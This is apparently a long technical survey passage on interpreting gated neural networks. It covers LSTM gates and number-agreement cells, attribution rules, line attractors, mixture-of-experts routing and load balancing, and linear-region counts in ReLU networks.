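| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 92.0% | 48.0% (unit 776) |
| Same, with an adverb added | 99.2% | 63.7% (unit 776) |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% (unit 776) |
| Subject directly before the verb | 100% | above 90%, whichever unit is off |

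Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. No other single unit consistently brought accuracy on the harder sentences down to chance (50%).

The gates of these two cells behave much as a person might have designed them. When the right kind of subject appears, the forget gate drops and the input gate opens, so the cell overwrites its old content. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, so the cell keeps the subject's number. The input gate closes one step late, and Lakretz and colleagues suggest this might help with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

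They also found a likely reason for this behavior. Unit 1150 is active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with another verb comes between them. Its weights into the two forget gates are extreme positive outliers (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations), and its weights into the two input gates are negative outliers (−16.2 and −7.2). While it is active, it pushes both number cells into the hold regime. So the network kept the number because another unit was tracking a property of the sentence, the unfinished link between subject and verb.

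The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the number cells. Lakretz and colleagues inferred the control of the gates from weights and activity, without forcing the gates open or shut. When they switched off unit 1150 together with the other units that tracked sentence structure, agreement across an intervening noun got worse, though in one condition the effect was only marginally significant.

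The circuit also leaves out ten short-range units, which store the number of the most recent noun, whatever its role in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues observed that when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range cells still nearly always held the correct number. Someone who read only those cells would therefore have failed to predict most of the errors, which may have occurred because the short-range units interfered. With the short-range units included, the account covers 13 of the network's 1,300 units, or 1%.

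### Splitting credit between a gate and a signal

Attribution methods give each input word a share of the output. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score backwards through the network so that the shares leaving a unit add up to the amount that reached it. At a sum, each term can receive its own value, but a product has no such natural division. If a gate of 0.8 multiplies a signal of −0.5, the result is −0.4, and whoever applies LRP has to choose how much of that to credit to the gate. The gate's share is passed back to the words that influenced the gate, so the choice changes which words appear important.

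Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared four rules in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. The table shows each rule applied to this product, followed by the rule's result on a test with a known answer. For the test, they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to subtract the second marked number in a sequence from the first. A good explanation should correlate at +1 with the first number and at −1 with the second.

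| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | −0.40 | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| In proportion to the two values | −1.07 | +0.67 | 0.031 | −0.084 |
| In proportion to their absolute values | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0.012 | −0.230 |
| Half each | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.077 | −0.289 |

The proportional rule credits the signal with +0.67, even though only the signal makes the product negative. The rule that gives all the credit to the signal was also the only one of the four to pass the subtraction test.

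Giving all relevance to the signal also worked best on real sentences. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from each sentence, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell. They scored each rule on a scale where 0 was the effect of deleting random words and 100 was the effect of deleting the words that mattered most when blanked out individually. This rule scored 97, and none of the other three scored above 15. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) adopted the same rule, treating each gate as a fixed weight that receives no relevance.

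A companion chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), gives a mathematical argument for the rule. A sigmoid gate never reaches 0, so the smallest change that brings the product to 0 is to set the signal to 0. The signal therefore gets all the credit for the product being nonzero. This argument depends on comparing the product with 0. If the signal is −0.5, for example, the product is −0.4 with the gate at 0.8 and −0.05 with the gate at 0.1, and the gate explains the entire difference between those two products.

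The same chapter describes a small game in which coins score only after the player has picked up a moneybag. A simplified LSTM, trained to predict the final score, stored the moneybag in memory and used that memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. The otherwise successful rule that gives all relevance to the signal assigned none to the moneybag, although no coin would have counted without it. The proportional and half-each rules both assigned it relevance. Because the signal-only rule gives no relevance to gates, it would also miss unit 1150's influence on grammatical number to the extent that the unit acts through them.

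On the arithmetic tasks, the rule's results also got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that these larger networks use their gates to store the numbers as well. So choosing the right rule requires knowing whether the gates carry information of their own, which is part of what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

### Keeping the interactions

Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition, which estimates what one phrase contributed by splitting every hidden state into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else. The method first has to split the gates. Because the sigmoid of a sum isn't the sum of the sigmoids, it adds the terms in every possible order and averages each term's effect. It then multiplies out the product of gate and signal.

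Suppose the phrase contributes 0.3 to a gate and the rest of the text 0.4, while the phrase contributes 0.5 to the signal and the rest −0.2. Then

(0.3 + 0.4)(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.21.

Contextual decomposition credits the phrase with 0.15, the only term whose factors both come from the phrase. The other 0.06 goes to everything else, including the interactions. Giving all relevance to the signal would credit the phrase with 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, more than twice as much. Both splits add up to the correct total and differ only in how they assign the mixed terms.

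Keeping the mixed terms apart helps with language. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the older methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also isolated the effect of a negation by subtracting the scores of a phrase's two parts from the score of the full phrase. This clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". In reviews with a long passage that contradicted the overall verdict, the method scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 at separating positive passages from negative ones, against 0.61 for the best alternative.

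The method gave near-perfect results on addition but failed on subtraction, where its correlations were −0.26 with the first number, which should have been +1, and −0.50 with the second. Arras and colleagues think the cause may be saturated gates, for which the averaged linear split is inaccurate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, a 2020 paper that builds on the method, adds that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions also introduces error. Subtraction depends on which number came first, and the LSTM has to use its gates to tell the two apart, so the method was unreliable in a case where the gates were essential.

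### The line attractor in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for fixed points rather than studying individual cells. Fixed points are hidden states that the network leaves almost unchanged when it receives a blank input. They found about 500 in each network. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the fixed points lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve and negative words the other. Neutral words barely moved it, and it stayed in place between pushes.

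Such a curve is called a line attractor, and the network was essentially using it to keep a tally of positive and negative words. To see how long the tally lasted, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the network near each fixed point with a linear approximation and calculated its eigenvalues. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. An average review had about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

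The same mechanism appeared in LSTMs, GRUs, a third gated design and plain networks without gates, although one plain network also oscillated. The plain networks are the best evidence on whether the gates or the dynamics explain how the networks solve the task. Because they solve it in the same way without gates, gates cannot be essential to the explanation. Gates may still make the solution easier to learn, since Can and colleagues showed that they readily produce slow modes.

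Gate values can be misleading about memory. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes that forget gates dominate the diagonal of the cell state's Jacobian, but the eigenvalues also depend on the other entries. For example, two cells might each have a forget gate of 0.9 and also receive 0.1 times the other's value at every step. Someone who read only the forget gates would conclude that each cell loses half its content in 6.6 steps. But the coupled cells have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.8, so their sum persists indefinitely while their difference halves about every three steps.

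The line attractor has limits as an explanation. The linear approximation was off by about 10% after a single step, and the errors accumulated, so the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A tally also ignores word order. On Yelp, a simple classifier that does the same scored 93.37%, the plain network 92.96%, the LSTM 95.05% and the GRU 95.84%. The tally therefore probably does not explain the two or three points by which the gated networks beat the plain one. On IMDB film reviews this gap largely disappeared, and the simple classifier beat all four networks.

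*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied how modifiers affect later words, which the earlier account had left out. It used a GRU and an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The GRU still had a line attractor, along with faster modes through which each modifier's effect faded. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that with N classes, the line becomes a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

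### Switching between linear systems

A single linear system cannot approximate a whole network, but several might, given a rule for switching between them. Fixed points found after training don't provide that rule. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained a second network alongside the first to provide it. The second network uses the current state to choose the point around which to linearize. Penalties during training kept these points close to true fixed points and the linear version close to the original network.

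One test of this method used a GRU with 100 units that had to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three channels. Each nonzero signal was +1 or −1, so there were eight combinations to remember, and the trained GRU had eight fixed points. The linear version of the GRU simulated entire trials with much less error than the usual method, which needed the GRU's true state at every step to stay accurate.

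This is a piecewise description of a gated network, in which each regime is a neighborhood of a fixed point. The position of the state determines the regime, so one can identify it without reading the gates. However, the penalties also shaped the GRU. Smith and colleagues trained it to be easy to approximate, so their results do not show that an ordinary GRU would divide into regimes as neatly.

### Finite automata

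A finite automaton goes further and replaces the continuous state with a short list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes extracting an automaton by feeding the network many strings, recording the hidden state after each one, merging the states that match, and noting where each symbol leads. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) instead builds the automaton from the network's outputs on chosen strings and corrects it when a counterexample is found.

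*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognize) must organize its states to match the automaton. The proof covers recurrent networks in general, so it does not rely on gates. The paper also reports that early attempts to find automata in networks worked very well on artificial languages.

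Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, built automata from networks' hidden states, rather than their gates, using two clustering methods. They also compared networks with different numbers of gates and concluded that gates are important "but the less the better", which is advice about designing a network that performs well.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends automaton extraction to very large or infinite alphabets, which matters because real inputs are often vectors of decimal numbers. Another recent paper, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, modifies both the network and its training to make extraction easier. The goal is to obtain an accurate transducer (an automaton that also produces output), not to understand a standard network.

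Automata are a poor way to describe networks that count. An automaton would need more than 500 states to match the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to compare runs of a's and b's. Reading the gates gives a far shorter description, which is that a cell stays in the accumulate regime.

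## How mixtures of experts divide the work

An LSTM gate scales a single number in a memory, while each gate in a mixture of experts scales the output of a whole sub-network, called an expert. A gating network, or router, uses the input to compute a weight for every expert. If the experts specialize, these weights might show what kind of input the network received. Whether they specialize depends strongly on the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

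### Cooperating and competing experts

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted several networks to divide a task among themselves without anyone specifying the division. Earlier systems had used the error of the experts' blended output as the loss. If d is the target, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its gate, with a softmax making the gates add up to 1, that loss is

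E = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)².

Each expert has to correct the error the others leave, so many experts end up contributing to every case.

For example, suppose the target is 1, two experts output 0.9 and 0.2, and both gates are 0.5. The blend is 0.55, which is 0.45 too low. Training raises both outputs equally, although the first was nearly right. If the gates stay the same, the error reaches zero when the experts output 1.35 and 0.65. Both experts are then wrong, so neither output means much by itself.

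Jacobs and colleagues instead imagined that the network picks one expert at random, using the gates as probabilities, and that the target is that expert's output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Their loss is the negative log of the probability of getting the target this way. Leaving out a constant, it is

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−(d − oᵢ)²/2σ²).

The gradient of this loss weights each expert by its responsibility, which is its own term in the sum divided by the whole sum:

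hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−(d − oᵢ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−(d − oⱼ)²/2σ²).

By Bayes' rule, hᵢ is the probability that expert i produced the target. The gate pᵢ is the network's estimate of that probability, made without using the target.

With σ² = 0.1, the exponential is 0.951 for the expert at 0.9 and 0.041 for the expert at 0.2. Since the gates are equal, the responsibilities are about 0.96 and 0.04. The table shows how strongly each of three losses pushes each expert's output upward. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the losses have different scales.

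| Loss | Push on the expert at 0.9 | Push on the expert at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Each expert's own error, weighted by its gate | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The loss in the middle row also makes experts compete, but at first it trains the worst expert hardest. The likelihood loss trains the better expert about three times as hard as the other, although the better expert's error is only an eighth as large.

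The gates learn from the same comparison. The likelihood loss changes each gate's score in proportion to hᵢ − pᵢ, here +0.46 and −0.46, so one training step of size 1 raises the better expert's gate from 0.50 to 0.71. That expert then gets a larger share of the training on similar inputs, so a small early advantage can grow into a specialty. How fast this happens depends on the variance, which Jacobs and colleagues fixed at 1. That value would give responsibilities of only 0.58 and 0.42 in this example.

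Calculating an expert's responsibility requires the target. When the network is in use, the target isn't available, so the gates must predict from the input alone which expert will do best.

### What the first mixtures learned

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two acoustic frequencies to describe each recording. The vowels formed two pairs, and the two vowels within a pair overlapped. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary. Mixtures of four and eight experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, as did ordinary networks with about as many parameters, but the mixtures needed only about half as many passes through the training data (1,124 and 1,083, against 2,209 and 2,435).

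In one run with eight experts, one expert learned to separate the first pair of vowels. Two others shared the second pair, where the best boundary is slightly curved and two straight lines fit it better than one. A person could name the first expert's job, but the other two divided their work according to the shape of the boundary. The remaining five had gate values close to zero. In every run, with four experts or eight, only two or three stayed in use.

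The input to the gating network can also strongly influence how the experts divide the work, as Nowlan and Hinton found on a vowel task in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*. The division can also be incomplete. An earlier speech recognizer by Hampshire and Waibel, which blended its experts, had a dedicated expert for each of five speakers but recognized the sixth, a man, by combining the experts for the other three men.

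### Hierarchies of experts

Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, arranged the gates in a tree. A gate at the top divides the input space into regions, gates below it divide those regions further, and the experts are at the ends of the branches. An expert's weight is the product of the gate values along its path. If the top gate gives a branch a weight of 0.7 and the next gate gives an expert on that branch 0.9, the expert's overall weight is 0.63.

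In a 1994 paper, Jordan and Jacobs trained such trees with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first holds the network fixed and calculates each expert's responsibility for each training case. The second holds the responsibilities fixed, refits each expert with the cases weighted by its responsibility for them, and refits the gates to predict the responsibilities. Refitting a linear expert is an ordinary weighted regression with an exact solution, so EM can need far fewer passes than gradient descent.

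The result resembles a decision tree with soft splits. A person can read the path to an expert as a series of questions about the input, as long as each gate is simple and its output is close to 0 or 1. If the outputs are near 0.5, the input follows several paths at once.

### Finding regimes in time series

Hinton, in the lecture *Mixtures of Experts*, recommends mixtures for data with several regimes in which the input and output are related differently. Weigend, Mangeas and Srivastava (1995), in *Nonlinear gated experts for time series*, applied them to series that switch between regimes. One of their series came from a computer that alternated between two processes, with a 2% chance of switching at each step:

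x_{t+1} = 1 − 2x_t²  (chaotic, without noise)

x_{t+1} = tanh(−1.2x_t + ε)  (not chaotic, with noise ε of variance 0.1)

The two processes look much the same when plotted over time, but they follow different rules and have different amounts of noise. Gated experts can use both differences because each expert learns its own prediction and noise level.

For example, suppose one expert's error distribution has a standard deviation of 0.05, another's has 0.5, and the gate weights them equally. If both predictions miss by 0.02, the first expert gets 90% of the responsibility. If both miss by 0.2, the second gets 99.6%. Both experts have the same error in each case, so their responsibilities differ only because their standard deviations do.

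*Time series analysis and prediction using gated experts*, a 1996 article on the same method, reports that the gating network correctly identified the regimes and that the learned noise levels were important for this. The experts also overfitted less than single networks. The tests covered a synthetic switching series, a laser's fluctuating intensity, and daily electricity demand in France. Only the synthetic series had regimes known in advance, so it is the clearest evidence that the gates found the right ones. For the laser and electricity data, people could judge whether the regimes looked sensible and whether they improved the forecasts.

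Gated experts forecast the laser data well without dividing it cleanly. The laser's oscillations repeatedly grow steadily and then collapse. In *Hybrid HMM/MLP models for time series prediction*, Rynkiewicz (1999) replaced the gate with a hidden Markov chain, which has a learned probability of moving from each regime to every other. This model had a normalized error of 0.0033 with two experts, compared with 0.0035 for the best gated model, which had six. One of its regimes covered the growing oscillations and the other the collapses, while the gated experts, according to Rynkiewicz, kept switching back and forth between states.

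One likely reason is that the gate makes a fresh choice at every step, while the Markov chain learns how likely each regime is to continue. Its probabilities of staying in the same regime were 0.994 and 0.975, which correspond to average durations of about 167 and 40 steps. The comparison somewhat favors the chain, because its clearest segmentation used the whole series, including values after the moment in question. Its forecasts of the next regime from past data alone were less clear. Treating steps separately is still a problem in newer models. *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (Sun, Kudrat and colleagues, 2026) warns that routers designed for text and images usually treat inputs as independent, so they can't properly follow a process that changes over time.

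### Checking the regimes of recent models

Quiblier, Friedman and Ricci (2025), in *MODE*, checked the regimes their model found against known ones. They mixed data points from two versions of the same system, such as predator and prey populations with two different growth patterns, and had the model sort them without labels. Each data point gave the system's state and the speed at which it was changing. The experts were equations, and training used the mixture likelihood, as in the 1991 mixture of experts.

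The adjusted Rand index is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a chance-level match. On three systems, it was 0.96, 0.96 and 0.999. A standard clustering method that fits Gaussian distributions to the points averaged 0.02, and a network trained on the true labels averaged 0.99.

This is strong evidence that competing experts can learn different laws, but it isn't evidence about gates, because the mixture weights in this test were the same for every input. MODE sorted the points by how well each equation fitted the observed change, and it was given the correct number of groups. When Quiblier and colleagues made the weights depend on the input, training tended to settle on equal weights for every expert. They had to add one penalty for undecided gates and another for uneven use of the experts.

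In *DeRegiME*, Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026) compared the regimes of a forecasting model with dated events. Each regime is a kind of uncertainty, such as calm or volatile, and all regimes share one main forecast. The gates for the British pound's exchange rate changed abruptly around the start of the eurozone debt crisis, and one regime of an illness series became active during outbreaks. These matches are plausible but weaker evidence than matches with known labels would be, because someone searching a long series can often find an event near a change in the gates.

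The regimes helped the forecasts. Across ten datasets, DeRegiME improved a score for predicted probabilities by 20.3% over the strongest comparison model. Wood and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushed each forecast toward a single regime. This can make the regimes easier to interpret, but it made the predictions worse, so they left it out.

Tests on data with known regimes can also show a router failing to separate them. Pandey (2026), in *More Experts, Worse Dynamics*, joined 500 steps of a chaotic series, 500 steps of a regular oscillation and 300 steps of mostly noise. A router with four experts sent most steps in all three regimes to the same expert, even though Pandey had first trained the router on the true regime labels and kept a penalty for unbalanced use of the experts. Models with four or eight experts predicted worse on average than a model with one.

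Pandey's model blends the rules by which the experts' hidden states change, rather than their predictions, and this causes an additional problem. Suppose two rules each rotate a state and shrink it to 95% of its size at every step, but their rotations differ by 90 degrees. An equal blend shrinks the state to 67% of its size at every step, so the state halves in 1.7 steps, compared with 13.5 under either rule alone. The blended model reduced the error on the chaotic series by 61%, but by smoothing away the chaotic pattern. The loss was the squared error of the blended model's prediction, which did not directly reward competition between experts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mixtures trained on the likelihood.

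A gate can be good at choosing among specialized experts even when joint training fails to produce them. *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) compared a learned gate with another rule for updating the experts' weights. When the experts had trained on the full switching data, both methods produced similar blends, and the gate helped only modestly. When the experts were already specialized and frozen, the gate's squared error was about a fifth of the other rule's (0.0016 against 0.0082).

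In *Fast Training of Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Forecasting via Expert Loss Integration*, El Mahtout and Ziel (2026) tried to encourage specialization by adding each expert's own error to the error of the blend. Their model had or tied for the lowest scaled error on five of six datasets. But the gates don't weight the added errors, so each expert has to forecast every case in its training window. This makes the experts more useful individually but may also make them more alike. El Mahtout and Ziel evaluated forecasting accuracy and speed, which can't show whether the experts correspond to regimes.

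### Running only a few experts

All the mixtures described so far can give every expert some weight, so every expert has to run. Sparse mixtures save computation by running only a few. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) put layers with up to thousands of experts between LSTM layers. Their largest network had 137 billion parameters but used only a small share of them for each token.

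In top-k routing, the router scores all the experts, keeps the k highest scores and replaces the rest with −∞ before applying the softmax. For example, with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Weight if all four run | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Weight with k = 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

This gate makes a hard choice of which experts run, but its weighting of the chosen experts is soft, meaning the weights vary smoothly. A small change in the input can still make the layer's output jump. If expert C's score rises just above B's, C replaces B with a weight of about 0.27.

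With k = 1, this formula gives the chosen expert a weight of 1 whatever the scores are, so training on the prediction error can't adjust the router. The Switch Transformer, a language model that uses one expert per token in each mixture layer, avoids this by calculating the softmax before choosing the expert. In the example, it would multiply expert A's output by 0.61.

Sparse language models also differ from the 1991 mixtures in their loss, which is usually the prediction error of the combined output. This loss encourages the chosen experts to cooperate. Two of them can correct each other's errors, like the pair that output 1.35 and 0.65, so the set of experts chosen together, the coalition, may be easier to interpret than any one of them. Experts compete through selection, because an expert that doesn't run gets no training signal from that token's prediction.

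### Collapse and load balancing

Selection creates a feedback loop. An expert that starts slightly better gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets even more. The router may end up using only a few experts, while the rest stay almost untrained. In the 1991 vowel task, unused experts did no harm because two or three experts were enough. In a large language model, unused experts waste memory, and overloaded experts delay the rest of the computation.

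Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the router's scores, so that other experts sometimes got a turn, and penalized uneven use. The Switch Transformer simplified the penalties to a single loss:

L = N · Σ fᵢPᵢ.

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and perfect balance, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4, so L = 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If one expert gets every token with a probability of 1, L = 4 × (1 × 1) = 4. The shares fᵢ come from counting tokens and have no useful gradient, so training acts through Pᵢ and lowers the probabilities of the busiest experts most.

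L can be near 1 even when the load is unbalanced. If the router always gives expert A a probability of 0.26 and the others about 0.247 each, A gets every token, yet L is only 1.04. Token counts are therefore a better check for collapse.

Load balancing can also work against a natural division of the data. Suppose 70% of a model's training text is English and 10% each is French, German and Python, and the model has four experts with k = 1. Perfect balance gives each expert 25% of the tokens. English needs almost three experts, so the other three languages can't each have their own. A balanced router has to split or merge the categories a person would expect, even if it could separate them accurately.

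Specialization also depends on the group of tokens over which the load is balanced. If the loss requires balance within a small batch that contains only Python, the router has to spread Python over all the experts. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, calculates the balancing loss over a much larger global batch to let experts specialize more. For time series, El Mahtout and Ziel cite a comparison in which balancing losses borrowed from language models could make forecasts worse.

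Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can accept. When an expert is full, extra tokens may skip it and continue unchanged along the residual stream. Whether an expert processes a token then depends partly on which other tokens are in the batch, so we can't explain the token's route from its text alone.

### Shared experts, small experts and biases

Forcing all experts to be equally busy can make them learn the same basics, such as English grammar. Researchers at DeepSeek addressed this with shared experts, which run for every token. The shared experts are meant to learn what most tokens need, leaving the other experts, called routed experts, free to learn rarer things. If this works, a list of the routed experts should be more informative, because the shared experts handle the common processing. But the list leaves out the shared experts' contribution, which may be large.

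DeepSeek divided the experts into smaller ones. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking 8 of 64 takes about the same computation but allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. Smaller experts can specialize more narrowly, and the router can combine them more flexibly. Each expert may be simpler, which would help someone trying to explain the network, but there are far too many combinations to study one by one.

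DeepSeek's later models balance the load on their experts mainly by adding a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses. During training, the bias rises if the expert has had too few tokens and falls if it has had too many. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weights on their outputs still come from the original scores.

Suppose a router must pick one of two experts, A with a score of 0.60 and B with a score of 0.50. If A has a bias of −0.15 and B has none, A's adjusted score is 0.45, and the router picks B. Someone who saw only the original scores would expect A. The router picked B partly because A was chosen too often during training, which has nothing to do with the current input. A useful router log therefore needs to record the biases as well as the scores.

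Routing can work even without a learned division of tokens. Roller and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, assigned tokens to experts with a fixed hash function, which can send the same word to the same expert every time, regardless of its meaning. These models performed about as well as models of that period with learned routers. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a router has found meaningful categories.

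### When a router can learn the clusters in the data

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, proved that a router can discover clusters in the data under certain conditions. In their classification problem, every input belongs to one of several clusters and consists of patches. One patch identifies the cluster. Another contains that cluster's feature, whose sign gives the correct label. A third contains a different cluster's feature, with a random sign, and the remaining patches are noise.

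With two clusters, for example, the sign of feature a gives the label in cluster A, and the sign of feature b gives it in cluster B. An input from cluster A also contains feature b with a random sign. A network that processes each patch separately and adds up the results can't distinguish the true feature, which gives the label, from the misleading one. Chen and colleagues proved that any such network misclassifies at least 12.5% of inputs when the true and misleading features are equally strong on average.

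A mixture of these same networks can get almost every input right. Early in training, the router treats the experts nearly equally, while random differences in their starting weights lead them to favor different clusters. The router then learns to recognize the patch that identifies the cluster and sends each input to an expert that handles it well. Each expert has a much simpler problem as a result, in which one feature gives the answer.

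The proof assumes that a linear router can recognize the clusters, that there are enough experts to cover all of them, and that the experts are nonlinear. Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggested that the mixture needed both the cluster structure and the nonlinearity to succeed. Pandey's router, by contrast, received only the current value and the magnitudes of the hidden state, which may not have been enough to identify the regime clearly.

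The theorem shows that gradient descent can find a division of the data into clusters when one exists, but not that language has such clusters or that people would have names for them. It also covers a router that picks one expert, whereas real routers usually choose several and work under balancing rules.

### How sparse open-weight models have become

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have moved from a few large experts to hundreds of small ones. In the table, routing sparsity is the share of a layer's routed experts that run for one token.

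| Model | Released | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Routing sparsity | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | 0 |
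| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 2025 | 512 | 10 | 2.0% | 1 |

Nvidia's Nemotron family and Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, use a design called LatentMoE. It maps each token's vector to a shorter one before the experts process it, then maps the result back to the original length. Shorter vectors reduce the computation each expert needs, so a model can use more experts for the same total computation.

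A model uses a larger share of its parameters for each token than of its routed experts, because some parts of the model run for every token. DeepSeek-V3 runs 3.1% of the routed experts in each mixture layer but uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%. The difference comes mainly from the attention blocks, the shared experts and the ordinary feed-forward blocks in the first three layers. The router in each of the other 58 layers selects eight experts, so a complete router log for one token contains 464 choices.

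## What linear-region counts measure

Researchers call the affine pieces of a ReLU network its linear regions. They often count these regions to measure complexity, on the intuition that a network with more pieces can fit a more complicated function. LSTMs and GRUs have no exact pieces to count, and the router in a mixture of experts adds its own boundaries, so the theory starts with ordinary ReLU networks.

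### How one layer divides its input

A ReLU unit computes relu(w · x + b), so its gate switches where w · x + b = 0. This boundary is a point with one input, a line with two, and a plane with three. In general it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. A layer of n units has n hyperplanes, which divide its input space into regions.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and three units, and so three lines. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second line crosses the first, and the crossing splits the second line into two stretches. Each stretch cuts a region in two, making four regions. The third line crosses both earlier lines and has three stretches, so it adds three regions, for a total of seven. By the same pattern, the tenth line adds ten regions, bringing the total to 56. These totals assume that the lines are in general position, meaning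 that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Lines drawn at random are practically certain to meet this condition.

In 1975 Thomas Zaslavsky published a count for any number of dimensions. The largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions is

Φ(n, d) = Σ C(n, j), for j from 0 to d,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and ten give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. If there are no more hyperplanes than dimensions, the sum is 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern can occur. If there are far more, it grows roughly as nᵈ/d!.

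Three units have eight possible activation patterns, but at most seven can occur when the input is two-dimensional. In an example from *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2020), the missing pattern is the one with all three units on. The layer maps the region with no units on to a single point, each region with one unit on to part of a line, and each region with two units on to part of a plane. A later layer can't divide a point, and it can't divide a line into as many pieces as a plane.

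### How depth multiplies regions

A layer can also fold its input, which lets the next layer make the same cut in several places at once. The tent map does this with two units:

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5).

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the tent map's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. This in effect folds the interval at its midpoint and stretches it back to full length. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4, so the next layer produces the same output for both. If the next layer is another tent map, the combined function has two peaks and four linear pieces, and each further tent map doubles the number of pieces.

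| Tent maps in sequence | Units | Pieces between 0 and 1 | Most pieces from one layer with as many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 21 |

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, generalized this construction. Take a network with n₀ inputs and L layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least n₀. They proved that some choice of weights gives it at least

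(Π ⌊nᵢ/n₀⌋^n₀) · Φ(n_L, n₀)

regions, where the product runs over every layer except the last and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To achieve this, each layer before the last divides its units equally among the input dimensions. With p units per dimension, it folds each dimension into p segments, which makes p^n₀ cells that all land on the same cube. The last layer cuts up that cube, and its cuts appear in every cell.

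For three layers of ten units on the plane, each of the first two layers makes 5² = 25 cells, and the last cuts each cell into 56, for a total of 25 × 25 × 56 = 35,000 regions. A single layer of 30 units can make at most 466. For ten layers of two units on a line, the bound is 2⁹ × 3 = 1,536. This is more than the tent maps produce because the last layer makes two cuts inside the folded interval, and a tent map makes only one.

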